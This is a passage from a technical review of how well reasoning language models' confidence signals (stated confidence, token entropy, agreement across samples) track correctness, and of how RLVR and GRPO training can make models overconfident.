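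The test covered four reasoning models on four benchmarks. In 15 of the 16 combinations, stated confidence predicted the later decision better than it predicted correctness. The median difference in AUROC was 0.16. Stated confidence still contained some information about correctness, and all the models abstained more often after wrong answers than after right ones.

That gap could appear even if stated confidence measures correctness. Suppose the rating is a noisy estimate of correctness and the model abstains whenever the rating falls below a threshold. The rating would then predict the decision very well, because the decision is computed from it, but right and wrong answers could have overlapping ratings.

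To separate these explanations, Kumaran used non-reasoning models, in which answer-token probabilities were the better guide to correctness (AUROC 0.62 to 0.80). After Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that those probabilities explained, the remainder still predicted the decision (median AUROC 0.64) but predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49). This supports the view that stated confidence contains a separate component tied to the decision. However, the argument depends on token probabilities capturing most of the evidence about correctness, and the same step is weaker for reasoning models, whose answer-token probabilities are often saturated.

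Kumaran found similar evidence in the activations of Gemma 4 31B with its thinking mode off. A probe trained on the hidden state immediately after the answer, before the model saw the second prompt, predicted the later decision with an AUROC of 0.94, while another predicted correctness with only 0.66. Shifting the activations in a direction associated with low stated confidence made the model abstain more often, even after Kumaran removed the part of that direction shared with token probability. A high rating may therefore mean mainly that the model is ready to give the answer.

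### Errors repeated in every sample

Comparing answers across rollouts can expose an error the model has committed to, as long as other rollouts take a different chain of reasoning. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied the cases where none do. They took a model's greedy answer to a factual question and randomly sampled 15 more. They called it a self-consistent error when all 16 answers were wrong and had the same meaning.

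On two sets of trivia and science questions, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, where the wrong answer varies between samples. The number of self-consistent errors, where the same wrong answer repeats, stayed about the same or rose slightly. Self-consistent errors can therefore make up a growing share of the remaining errors as a model improves. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 for detecting inconsistent errors, but only 0.36 to 0.54 for self-consistent ones. This drop follows almost directly from how self-consistent errors are defined, since answers that repeat across samples have an entropy near zero.

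Signals that don't use agreement also got worse, which the definition does not guarantee. The AUROC of token probabilities fell from 0.65–0.86 to 0.46–0.63, and that of probes trained and tested on the same dataset fell from 0.86–0.96 to 0.75–0.86. The probes kept more of their ability to detect errors than any training-free method did, so the hidden states still contained some information about the error.

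A second model can detect some of these errors. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. But the models in this experiment answered factual questions directly, without long reasoning. Bahuguna cites research by Zhang and colleagues in which GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered about 90% of financial questions correctly. When the researchers reworded the questions, 60% of the errors had a consistency score of at least 0.8. The two models also shared consistent errors 3.5 times as often as they would if their errors were independent, so a second model is not a fully independent check.

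### Reasoning switched on and off in the same weights

None of these experiments shows whether writing out a chain of reasoning makes repeated errors more likely. Reasoning models and ordinary ones usually also differ in their training data and methods, so comparing them would not isolate the effect of the reasoning. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, avoided this problem by using Qwen3, which has a thinking mode that can be switched on or off without changing the weights. The 8-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions answered every problem eight times in each mode, across three open-ended maths benchmarks and two multiple-choice ones.

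The main measure is the collision index, the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem, drawn at random, are identical. If a problem has n wrong answers and nₐ of them give the answer a, the index is

C = Σₐ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

Suppose six of eight rollouts are wrong, four of them giving 40 and two giving 7. Then C = (4 × 3 + 2 × 1) / (6 × 5) = 0.47. The index would be 1 if all six gave the same answer and 0 if all six gave different answers. Althoubi averaged the index over all problems with at least two wrong answers.

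| Benchmark | 8B, reasoning off | 8B, reasoning on | 32B, reasoning off | 32B, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.379 | 0.509 | 0.297 | 0.487 |
| AIME | 0.141 | 0.263 | 0.096 | 0.193 |
| AMC | 0.218 | 0.253 | 0.163 | 0.594 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.650 | 0.771 | 0.609 | 0.744 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.601 | 0.748 | 0.590 | 0.771 |

The index rose in all ten comparisons, with a median increase of 0.133. If the comparisons were independent and a rise were as likely as a fall, the probability of ten rises would be about 0.001. However, the comparisons are not fully independent, because both models answered the same problems. Only six of the ten confidence intervals exclude zero, so the evidence is mainly that the index rose every time.

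Reasoning also reduced the number of distinct answers. On MATH-500, which has 500 problems, the count fell from 522 to 339 for the 8B model and from 542 to 334 for the 32B model. Part of this drop reflects fewer mistakes. The 8B model's accuracy per sample rose from 84.5% to 95.7%, which cut failed samples from about 620 to about 170. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, the answers covered all four or ten options in both modes, but wrong answers matched each other more often with reasoning on.

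The gain in accuracy also means that the two averages cover different problems. On MATH-500, the 8B model had at least two wrong answers on 117 problems with reasoning off but on only 25 with it on, and those 25 may be unusual. Althoubi therefore repeated the analysis on problems where both modes had at least two wrong answers. The index rose in all nine comparisons that had enough problems, by a median of 0.124. This suggests that the difference in problems explains little of the effect, although only three of the nine intervals exclude zero.

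One possible explanation, which the experiment did not test, is that a longer chain lets the model catch random slips. Such slips produce different wrong answers across attempts, whereas misreading the question tends to produce the same one each time. If reasoning removes mostly slips, the remaining wrong answers will be more alike. The experiment also doesn't show what reinforcement learning contributed, since both modes use the same trained weights.

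The study is a single-author preprint that used one random seed. Althoubi recorded 16 predictions before running the relevant analyses. Of these, 11 held, four failed and one held in part. Comparisons with other model families gave weaker support. On MATH-500, each of the four reasoning settings had a higher collision index than any of the four non-reasoning ones, but the two groups overlapped on GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro.

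### A confidence signal that changed direction

Althoubi also fitted a linear model that predicts correctness from six signals, including agreement, response length and the log-probability of the answer tokens. For Qwen3-8B, the weight on answer log-probability was +0.129 with reasoning off and −0.176 with it on. For Qwen3-32B, the weight was negative in both modes, at −0.080 with reasoning off and −0.379 with it on.

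Althoubi takes the reversal at 8B to mean that, with reasoning on, higher confidence at the answer token predicts a wrong answer. Commitment would fit that reading, because the log-probability would then reflect how firmly the chain had settled on an answer. But each weight measures what a signal adds once the other five are known, so confidence can have a negative weight even if confident answers are right more often overall, for instance because agreement already accounts for the useful part of the signal. The weights also come from a single fit for each model, without confidence intervals. They do not establish a general rule, but they are a reason to recheck a signal's direction whenever the reasoning mode changes.

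Across eight model settings, the entropy of the answer tokens had an average AUROC between 0.453 and 0.621, while entropy over the eight final answers had an average between 0.828 and 0.879. But concentrated errors seem to weaken signals based on several rollouts somewhat. On the four benchmarks other than MATH-500, switching reasoning on lowered the AUROC of agreement from 0.869 to 0.805 for the 8B model and from 0.893 to 0.830 for the 32B model.

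### What concentrated errors cost a majority vote

Majority voting works best when wrong answers scatter, so a higher collision index should make it less useful. Althoubi's results do not show this when gains are measured relative to each group's error rate. On MATH-500, voting among eight samples instead of using one raised accuracy by 1.1 points in the reasoning models and by 3.5 points in the others, but the reasoning models were already about 96% accurate. Voting cut the error rate by about a quarter in both groups. On the other benchmarks, it cut the error rate more in the reasoning models, by 16.3% compared with 9.1%.

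Concentrated errors do little harm to voting overall because reasoning also leaves fewer problems wrong. The spread of wrong answers matters mainly when fewer than half of the samples are right, since a correct majority wins however the errors are distributed. Averaged over the ten Qwen3 comparisons, the share of such problems fell from 36.9% to 13.6% with reasoning on. Among these problems, when at least one sample was right, the vote picked the right answer 9.8% of the time for reasoning models and 14.4% for the others. This difference is consistent with concentrated errors hurting voting, but there were too few problems to rule out chance. Giving more weight to confident votes did not significantly improve the results.

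A small average effect can hide large effects on individual questions. Bahuguna found that voting among 64 samples raised Qwen2.5-7B's overall accuracy on GPQA Diamond from 34.2% to 36.9%, but lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions.

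## Confidence and accuracy on hard problems

What a confident answer is worth depends on how often the model is right in the first place. Suppose a signal reads "high" on 90% of a model's right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. If the model's accuracy is a, Bayes' rule gives the share of high readings that belong to right answers:

0.9a / (0.9a + 0.3(1 − a))

When 80% of a model's answers are correct, 92% of its answers with high confidence are correct. This falls to 43% when overall accuracy is 20%, and to 14% when it is 5%. The confidence signal's AUROC is 0.80 in all three cases, because AUROC measures how well the signal separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of how many there are of each.

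A high confidence reading triples the odds that an answer is right. At 20% accuracy, the odds rise from 1:4 to 3:4, so the answer is still more likely to be wrong than right. For 92% of answers with high readings to be right at that accuracy, fewer than 2% of wrong answers could have high readings.

### The hard-easy effect

Calibration also fails when the share of questions the model gets right changes. Suppose the same signal reads high on 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, and someone calibrates it on questions that the model gets right half the time. A high reading then means a confidence of 75% and a low one means 12.5%. If the questions become easier or harder but the 90% and 30% rates stay the same, average confidence changes less than accuracy does.

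| Accuracy | High readings that are correct | Average confidence | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 92% | 61% | −19 points |
| 50% | 75% | 50% | 0 |
| 20% | 43% | 39% | +19 points |
| 5% | 14% | 33% | +28 points |

People, too, are overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern psychologists call the hard-easy effect. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, credit the finding to Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1977). They argue that the simplest explanation is regression to the mean. Difficulty lowers accuracy directly, but confidence falls less because it is only a noisy signal of accuracy.

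In a preregistered study, Michael and colleagues asked 11 language models for numerical probabilities on six sets of questions. Average confidence was 88% and average accuracy was 79%. Nearly all the models were underconfident on science trivia and SAT reading questions, where they did well. They tended to be overconfident on logic problems from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, where accuracy averaged 58.6%.

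Those tests differ in subject as well as difficulty, so the researchers built LifeEval, which varies only difficulty. Given a person's sex and current age, the model predicts the age at death and states the probability that the prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The real probability comes from official US life tables. For the one-year range, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, while the real probability was 9.6%.

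Overconfidence rose with difficulty much less in the five reasoning models than in the six chat models. Michael and colleagues regressed overconfidence on difficulty and found an average slope of 0.168 for the reasoning models and 0.732 for the chat models. (A slope of 1 would mean, roughly, that confidence did not respond to difficulty at all.) The two groups were almost equally accurate, so they differed in calibration. But difficulty is easy to notice in LifeEval because each question includes the width of the range, while a hard maths problem includes no such indication of its difficulty.

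### Calibration on mathematics and science benchmarks

A reliability diagram groups answers into bins by confidence and plots the accuracy of each bin. Ma and colleagues drew one for each of several models on problems from the AMC 2023 and AMC 2024 competitions. Every model had an expected calibration error (ECE) above 0.3, and in most bins accuracy was far below confidence. Ma and colleagues do not specify which confidence signal they used when they describe the diagrams, so these values may not be comparable with those for stated confidence.

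*Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) measured the calibration and discrimination of models' stated confidence on six benchmarks. The table gives the results for the non-reasoning model DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

| Benchmark | V3 accuracy | V3 ECE | V3 AUROC | R1 accuracy | R1 ECE | R1 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 23.0% | 0.570 | 0.798 | 68.0% | 0.136 | 0.942 |
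| GPQA Diamond | 48.5% | 0.354 | 0.719 | 68.7% | 0.082 | 0.793 |
| SuperGPQA | 39.3% | 0.427 | 0.645 | 60.3% | 0.160 | 0.657 |
| LiveBench reasoning | 50.0% | 0.389 | 0.696 | 89.3% | 0.081 | 0.908 |
| FreshQA | 52.4% | 0.356 | 0.740 | 53.5% | 0.299 | 0.767 |
| SimpleQA | 21.4% | 0.515 | 0.695 | 29.7% | 0.324 | 0.705 |

If confidence exceeds accuracy in every bin, ECE equals average confidence minus accuracy. On that assumption, DeepSeek-V3 showed an extreme form of the hard-easy effect. Its average confidence was about 80% on AIME and 84% on GPQA Diamond, although it was right twice as often on GPQA.

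DeepSeek-R1 had a lower ECE and a higher AUROC on all six benchmarks. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) also found that reasoning models state their confidence more accurately than non-reasoning ones. Zeng and colleagues found that two models had a lower ECE on every maths, science and reasoning benchmark after additional reinforcement learning. These gains are in stated confidence, and training can affect token probabilities differently.

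Zeng and colleagues report a less favourable finding in the same paper, which partly reflects how often each model was wrong. They also measured how precisely low confidence picks out errors. On AIME, Qwen2.5-32B scored 0.959, but a version fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning scored only 0.753. They suggest that fine-tuning made errors harder to separate. But a random ranking would score the share of errors, which was 90% for the original model and 34% for the fine-tuned one. The original model therefore barely beat chance, while the fine-tuned model scored more than twice its chance level. AUROC, which does not depend on the share of errors, rose from 0.695 to 0.813 after fine-tuning.

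Reasoning models can be badly overconfident even when they improve on their predecessors. In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested four reasoning models from late 2024 and early 2025, including o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models often stated confidence above 85% in wrong answers, and more reasoning effort raised their confidence further. Calibration was good on knowledge-retrieval tasks but poor on questions that required graduate-level expertise.

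Mei and colleagues warn that high accuracy can mask overconfidence. They had models look for flaws in the first chain of reasoning before giving a new confidence estimate. This improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 but worsened it for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

### Agreement on graduate-level questions

Agreement among samples can overstate accuracy just as much. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers that 53 participants in a graduate computer-science course had collected from GPT-4.1 models. Each participant sampled 50 answers per question. On GPQA Diamond, the full-size GPT-4.1 reached an agreement of at least 0.8 in 77% of cases, and 48% of those majority answers were wrong (95% confidence interval 40% to 56%). Its expected calibration error was 0.41.

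Base rates alone do not explain this result, because high agreement was also a weak sign of a right answer. It raised the chance that GPT-4.1's majority answer was right by only four points, from 48% across all cases to 52%. Ding's figures imply that agreement was high for about 83% of right majority answers and 71% of wrong ones, so high agreement multiplied the odds of being right by about 1.2, compared with 3 in the invented example above. Agreement was more informative for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini when participants prompted it to reason step by step. It was high for about 73% of right answers and 39% of wrong ones, so high agreement multiplied the odds by 1.9.

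The data are limited because GPT-4.1 is not a reasoning model, and the participants wrote their own prompts, may have shared code, and did not record which version of each model they used. Ding repeated the comparison with fixed versions on 48 questions, with 20 samples each. Both models were right on 48% of the questions, but average agreement was 0.89 for GPT-4.1 and 0.82 for the mini model. GPT-4.1 again had the higher ECE (0.41 compared with 0.34), though the sample was too small to rule out chance.

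Some of the agreement also came from the order of the options. Althoubi reports that the majority answer's accuracy fell from 50% to 29% when Ding permuted the options. Random guessing would give 25%.

*The Detection-Extraction Gap* (2026) found that in reasoning models too, agreement between samples separates right from wrong answers less well on GPQA. The researchers had each model complete the first tenth of a chain of reasoning eight times. On MATH-500, a 32-billion-parameter model's continuations agreed 98.8% of the time on problems it solved and 67.1% on those it got wrong. For an 8-billion-parameter model on GPQA, the figures were 60.5% and 44.8%. At least six of the eight continuations agreed on 2 of the 17 wrong MATH-500 problems and on 4 of the 10 wrong GPQA problems. These counts are small, and the change of model may explain part of the difference.

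### The guessing ceiling

GPQA has four options per question, so a model that guesses at random is right 25% of the time on average. No confidence signal can separate its correct guesses from its wrong ones, because the model had the same information in both cases. Guessing therefore limits how well any signal can distinguish right answers from wrong ones on a multiple-choice test.

Suppose a model either knows the answer or guesses evenly among k options. Each lucky guess comes with k − 1 unlucky ones on average, so at accuracy a, lucky guesses make up (1 − a)/(k − 1) of all answers. A perfect signal would rank every known answer above every wrong one but would tie lucky guesses with wrong answers. Its AUROC would be

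maximum AUROC = 1 − (1 − a) / [2a(k − 1)]

With four options, this ceiling is 0.93 at 70% accuracy, 0.75 at 40%, and 0.5 at 25%. On AIME, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, it is almost 1 at any ordinary accuracy.

DeepSeek-R1 had nearly the same accuracy on AIME (68.0%) and GPQA Diamond (68.7%), but its AUROC was 0.942 on AIME and 0.793 on GPQA. Guessing among all four options would limit the AUROC on GPQA to at most 0.92, which accounts for little of the gap. If the model could always narrow a guess to two options, the limit would be 0.77, low enough to account for all of it. These results do not show how many options the model can eliminate.

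At the same accuracy, DeepSeek-R1 showed better discrimination on AIME but better calibration on GPQA, where its ECE was 0.082 compared with 0.136 on AIME. A model can be well calibrated even when it guesses, because it can report 25% confidence for a blind guess.

### Difficulty and unfamiliarity

LifeEval shows that difficulty alone can cause overconfidence. A model's confidence can also be unreliable because the model lacks the relevant knowledge, and accuracy alone does not distinguish the two causes.

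Zeng and colleagues tested Skywork-OR1-32B, whose reinforcement learning focused on mathematics. It scored 51.3% on AIME and 50.4% on SuperGPQA, a set of science questions. Yet it was less well calibrated on SuperGPQA (ECE of 0.298, against 0.183 on AIME), and its confidence was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUROC of 0.665, against 0.928). Accuracy was almost the same on both benchmarks, so it cannot explain either difference. Greater familiarity with maths is one explanation, although guessing could also account for part of the gap in AUROC.

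Results on factual questions are similar. Fine-tuning the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning lowered its ECE from 0.760 to 0.342 on AIME but raised it from 0.625 to 0.719 on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. More reasoning cannot supply a fact that the model never learned, though it can help with a hard derivation.

Reasoning models also declined fewer questions. On SimpleQA and FreshQA combined, Qwen2.5-32B left 2,492 questions unanswered, while the fine-tuned version left 76 and Skywork left 63. The ECE values cover only attempted questions, so each model's value is based on a different set of questions.

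Mei and colleagues found good calibration on knowledge retrieval, which seems to contradict these results. The likely reason is that "knowledge" covers both facts that most models know and the obscure ones in SimpleQA, where even DeepSeek-R1 was right less than a third of the time. None of these studies varied familiarity while holding everything else constant, so its separate effect remains uncertain.

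### Studies in which entropy predicts errors

Entropy can still reveal errors on hard problems. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang et al., 2026) splits a small reasoning model's solutions to AMC and AIME problems into steps. The model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. Gemini 3 Pro marked the steps that introduced an error, and people checked its labels. More than 85% of the transitions from valid to invalid reasoning came in the first 30% of the solution. Average token entropy spiked at these transitions, and invalid steps had higher entropy overall than valid ones.

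Zhu and colleagues sampled new continuations from the last valid step of each failed solution. For more than 20% of these solutions, at least one continuation reached the right answer. This fits the spike in entropy, since the model still had other ways to continue at that point.

The spikes are evidence that entropy helps distinguish invalid steps from valid ones, but they do not establish how well a spike predicts an error, because entropy also rises at harmless choices between methods. Exactly one step was invalid in 43.5% of the solutions, so even a modest false-alarm rate could produce more spikes at valid steps than at invalid ones.

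Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ERR+*, compared whole rollouts on AIME 2024 and found that token entropy dropped more sharply in correct ones. In their example, entropy fell steadily in the correct rollout after an initial period of exploration but stayed high in the incorrect one. Gwak and colleagues found a similar pattern on AIME 2025. However, the average curves pool rollouts from all the problems, and correct rollouts come disproportionately from easier problems. Part of the difference may therefore reflect how hard the problems are, which doesn't help identify the right answer among several to the same problem.

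The most careful test is *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (Cochran, 2026), which reproduces a paper that Zhao published earlier that year. Cochran registered the hypotheses and analysis plan before the main runs. Zhao's method stops a chain of reasoning after each step, samples five short completions, and computes the entropy of their final answers. Zhao had reported that a chain is more likely to be correct if this entropy never rises from one step to the next, but that the total drop in entropy did not predict correctness.

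Cochran tested four models on all of GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and MATH-500. The first finding held. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, chains whose entropy never rose were 9.6 percentage points more accurate than the rest on GSM8K and 27.5 points more accurate on MATH-500. On GSM8K, accuracy fell from 88.8% with no rises to 84.2% with one, 69.9% with two and 47.1% with three or more. The number of rises predicted correctness for every model on both benchmarks.

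The second finding depended on the benchmark. For the same model, the correlation between the total entropy drop and correctness was −0.018 on GSM8K but +0.414 on MATH-500. Entropy was more informative on MATH-500 even though the benchmark was harder, with accuracy of 50.5% compared with 84.6% on GSM8K. Lower accuracy does not necessarily make a signal worse at distinguishing correct answers from wrong ones.

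In an exploratory comparison, entropy after the last step had a higher AUROC than the simple never-rises test for all models and benchmarks. On MATH-500, in a run that kept the full text of the chains, its AUROC was 0.772. But Cochran had judged correctness by the majority answer among the same five completions used to compute the entropy. Using the answer in the original chain instead lowered the AUROC to 0.698. Both values are well above chance, but the difference shows how much using the same completions to measure entropy and judge correctness can inflate the AUROC.

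The results for reasoning models are weaker. Cochran tested only one, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Only 17 of its 1,319 chains on GSM8K and 3 of its 500 on MATH-500 had no rise in entropy, too few for the absence of rises to be a useful test of correctness. The number of rises still predicted correctness. A 600-token limit also cut off many of the model's chains before they reached an answer.

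### When falling entropy tracks the truth

Falling answer entropy means that the model is settling on an answer, but the answer may be wrong. Gonzàlez i Català, Montañez and colleagues (2026), in *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption*, state the condition under which the fall is good news. Let δ be the drop in answer entropy produced by a step, and let Δ be the change in the log-probability of the correct answer. The assumption is that

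E[Δ | δ > 0] > 0

On average, the reasoning steps that make the model more certain must also make the correct answer more probable, though individual steps may do the opposite. Gonzàlez i Català and colleagues argue that training on general text does not guarantee this, because it rewards predictable continuations whether or not they lead to correct answers. Training on correct worked solutions, or rewarding correct answers, connects the reasoning more directly to correctness.

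Testing the assumption at every step would take too much computation, so they measured a related correlation in 16 models, between the entropy of the answer and the negative log-probability of the correct answer. They estimated both at several points along each chain. A positive correlation means that the correct answer becomes more probable as entropy falls, and a negative one means that it becomes less probable.

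| Model | GSM8K | MATH (algebra) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, base | −0.32 | −0.39 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, instruction-tuned | 0.74 | 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, instruction-tuned | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7B | 0.80 | −0.77 |

Instruction tuning usually strengthened the correlation between falling entropy and correctness, and a controlled fine-tuning experiment suggested that the training itself was responsible. On the harder MATH problems, the correlation was near zero or negative for many smaller models but strongly positive for the largest instruction-tuned ones. The researchers conclude that falling entropy stops being a sign of correctness when a task exceeds the model's ability.

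The distilled DeepSeek-R1 model fits that conclusion poorly. Its correlation on MATH was the most negative, yet in Zeng and colleagues' tests a 14-billion-parameter model of the same kind solved 46.7% of AIME problems, which are much harder. Cochran's experience with truncated chains suggests that a limit on response length is another possible cause, but nobody has tested this here.

### A signal that changes direction between benchmarks

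In *When Thinking Hurts*, Singal (2026) used the average token entropy of the final answer to predict false positives, where the model says "yes" but the truth is "no". The model was Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, which reasons about images before answering. The relationship between entropy and false positives ran in opposite directions on two benchmarks. POPE asks whether a particular object is in a photograph, and HallusionBench has harder questions about charts, visual illusions and edited images.

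The AUROC was 0.726 on HallusionBench, where false positives tended to have higher entropy than other answers, as expected. It was only 0.392 on POPE, where false positives tended to have lower entropy, so a filter that rejected high-entropy answers would have been more likely to keep them than other answers.

Singal traces the reversal to a general preference for "yes". On POPE, the model was more confident when it answered "yes" than when it answered "no", whether or not the answer was right. Every false positive is a "yes", so false positives looked confident as a group. When Singal compared them only with correct "yes" answers, the AUROC rose to 0.492, which is about chance. On HallusionBench, the harder questions made answer entropy vary more, and this variation outweighed the preference for "yes".

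The reversal is specific to false positives, of which POPE produced only 34. For errors of both kinds, answer entropy had an AUROC of 0.554 on POPE and 0.602 on HallusionBench, so higher entropy weakly predicted errors on both. Entropy averaged over the reasoning did better, with 0.636 and 0.768. In two other models, answer entropy still predicted errors among "yes" answers on POPE. Its AUROC was 0.716 in GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, which also reasons before answering, and 0.899 in a version of Qwen3-VL that answers directly.

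## How rewarding correct answers makes models overconfident

The measurements so far mostly describe finished models and don't show how training changed their confidence. In RLVR, a correct answer earns a reward of 1, while a wrong answer or an abstention earns 0. If a model's answer has probability p of being right, its expected reward is p for answering and 0 for writing "I don't know". Answering is therefore better whenever p is above 0, even if the answer is almost certainly wrong.

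### Guessing and doubt

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare this to an exam that gives no marks for a blank, where students do best by guessing. They asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for the lead author's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. Even a random date is right about once in 365 attempts, so guessing has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. If a wrong answer lost one point, the model would do better to abstain whenever its chance of being right was below one half.

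Kalai and colleagues apply the argument mainly to benchmarks. A model that guesses when unsure will outscore an otherwise identical model that abstains, so developers who want high scores will favour models that guess. RLVR uses the same scoring during training, so the incentive to guess acts on every update.

GRPO can reinforce a lucky guess more strongly than a justified answer. If only one of 16 rollouts is correct, and only by a guess, its advantage is +3.87. The other 15 get −0.26 each, whether they end in a wrong answer or in "I don't know". On an easier question where 12 of 16 rollouts reach the correct answer by sound reasoning, each of those 12 gets only +0.58. The reward is also the same for "probably 41" and "certainly 41".

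This incentive should make models abstain less often, and they do. In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) found that DeepSeek-V3 left 480 factual questions unanswered and DeepSeek-R1 only 81. But fewer abstentions don't always mean worse calibration. On the questions that both models attempted, R1 was more accurate (34.6% compared with 27.5%) and its stated confidence was better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.317 compared with 0.496.

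The similar drop in the Qwen2.5 models came from supervised fine-tuning, not directly from reinforcement learning. At 14 billion parameters, fine-tuning on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning cut the number of unanswered questions from 1,136 to 102, and a version with reinforcement learning left 103. DeepSeek-R1 already answered nearly everything, so imitating it left almost no abstentions for reinforcement learning to remove.

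### Confidence during a GRPO run

Token probabilities show how confident a model is in the answers it gives, which abstention counts don't. Ma and colleagues tracked these probabilities while training Qwen3-8B with GRPO on maths problems. They used the model's non-thinking mode, sampled eight rollouts per problem and applied no penalty for drifting from the original policy. On AIME 2024, average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 in roughly 120 steps, and its variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. They report that positive calibration error rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

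The paper defines confidence as the product of the probabilities of all the tokens in a response. That formula is very unlikely to give an average of 0.88, because a 1,000-token response would need a typical token probability of 0.9999. The values look more like geometric means of the token probabilities. If so, the raw probability of a 1,000-token response rose from roughly 10⁻⁵⁶ to 10⁻⁹. A geometric mean of 0.98 describes how predictable the wording is and doesn't imply a 98% chance that the answer is right.

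The calibration figures also have problems. The values 0.312 and 0.362 match the paper's averages over five benchmarks, not its AIME 2024 values, which are 0.431 and 0.505. Positive calibration error counts only the overconfident bins, so it can't exceed ECE, yet the trained model's ECE on AIME 2024 was only 0.370. ECE also can't be smaller than the difference between average confidence and accuracy. With an accuracy of 42.5% and an ECE of 0.370, average confidence was at most 0.80, which conflicts with the reported rise to above 0.98 unless the two evaluations computed confidence differently.

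AUROC is a safer measure because it ignores scale. After training, it fell on four of the five benchmarks for token confidence and on all five for stated confidence, where the average dropped from 0.609 to 0.532. ECE improved on all five for both signals because accuracy rose, but the model's confidence became less useful for finding the remaining errors.

A change in which problems the model gets wrong could also lower AUROC. In *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) avoided this by comparing only rollouts for the same question. They used perplexity as the confidence signal in Qwen2.5-Math models and averaged the AUROC over questions. The average fell steadily during GRPO training while accuracy rose. The same happened with GSPO, a related algorithm that optimises whole sequences instead of single tokens.

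### What Proposition 4.1 proves

Ma and colleagues argue that overconfidence follows from the objective itself. For a question x, RLVR maximises the total probability of the correct responses:

J = Σ π(y | x), summed over all correct responses y

In Proposition 4.1, they claim that, unless the objective also rewards entropy, every optimal policy gives a single correct response a probability of 1. The proof relies on J being linear. A linear function on the set of probability distributions reaches its maximum at a corner of that set, where one response has all the probability.

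However, other distributions reach the same maximum. If two responses are correct, J equals 1 whether their probabilities are 0.5 and 0.5 or 0.9 and 0.1. According to the detailed proof in the appendix, any distribution over correct responses is optimal. The objective therefore allows the policy to concentrate on one response but doesn't force it to.

If a problem has only one correct answer, every optimal policy gives it with probability 1, so answer entropy is zero however much the reasoning varies. That certainty is justified, because an optimal policy makes no errors on the problem. Overconfidence requires wrong answers, which the proposition does not cover.

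### How the updates concentrate probability

The gradient steps can produce the concentration that the objective only permits. Take a policy that chooses among three complete responses. A and B are correct and have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, while C is wrong and has 0.6. If each response has its own logit, an exact gradient step changes the logit of response y in proportion to

π(y) × (R(y) − J)

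where R(y) is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. At the start J is 0.4, so A's logit rises by 0.18 units and B's by 0.06. A gains three times as much only because it was already three times as likely. The growing lead then increases A's share of the next step. By the time J reaches 0.99, A has a probability of 0.95 and B has 0.04, although both are correct. If training continues indefinitely, A ends up with everything.

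A real network doesn't have a separate parameter for each response, so the outcome is less certain. But real training uses a small number of rollouts, and a correct response that never appears among them gets no direct reinforcement.

The example explains why a policy might settle on one correct solution, but the fall in AUROC also depends on what happens to wrong responses. Wang and colleagues report that the perplexity of wrong responses fell along with that of correct ones. They attribute this to overfitting on easy questions, which sharpens the whole output distribution.

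They also show that GRPO's gradient, without the division by the standard deviation, matches that of a simple ranking objective. For a correct and an incorrect rollout of the same question, the objective is the correct rollout's average log-probability minus the incorrect one's. Because the objective is linear, widening a positive gap raises it as much as reversing a negative gap by the same amount. Suppose three pairs have gaps of 0.1, 0.1 and −0.1, and training changes them to 0.6, −0.05 and −0.1. The sum of the gaps rises from 0.1 to 0.45, but the number of correctly ranked pairs falls from two to one.

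The theorem proves only that GRPO can improve its objective while the ranking deteriorates. The evidence that the ranking actually deteriorates is the measured AUROC.

### Confidence on problems the model cannot solve

If no rollout solves a problem, that problem has no effect on the update, so the reward does not discourage confident errors on it. Updates from other problems still change the parameters the model uses to answer it.

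Ma and colleagues explain the carry-over by noting that a policy's logits vary continuously with its input, so a very large margin between the leading response and the rest on a training problem should persist on similar problems. The correct answer, however, can change abruptly. For example, asking how many positive multiples of 7 are below 100 differs by only one digit from asking the same about 8, but the answers are 14 and 12. A model that had become certain of 14 on the first question could remain certain of it on the second.

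This could explain confident errors on near copies of training problems, but we can't tell from the argument how far the effect extends. A broader explanation is that the model writes much of the same text, such as routine algebra and stock phrases, on problems it solves and problems it fails. Reinforcing that text on solved problems would make it more predictable in wrong responses too, which would fit their falling perplexity.

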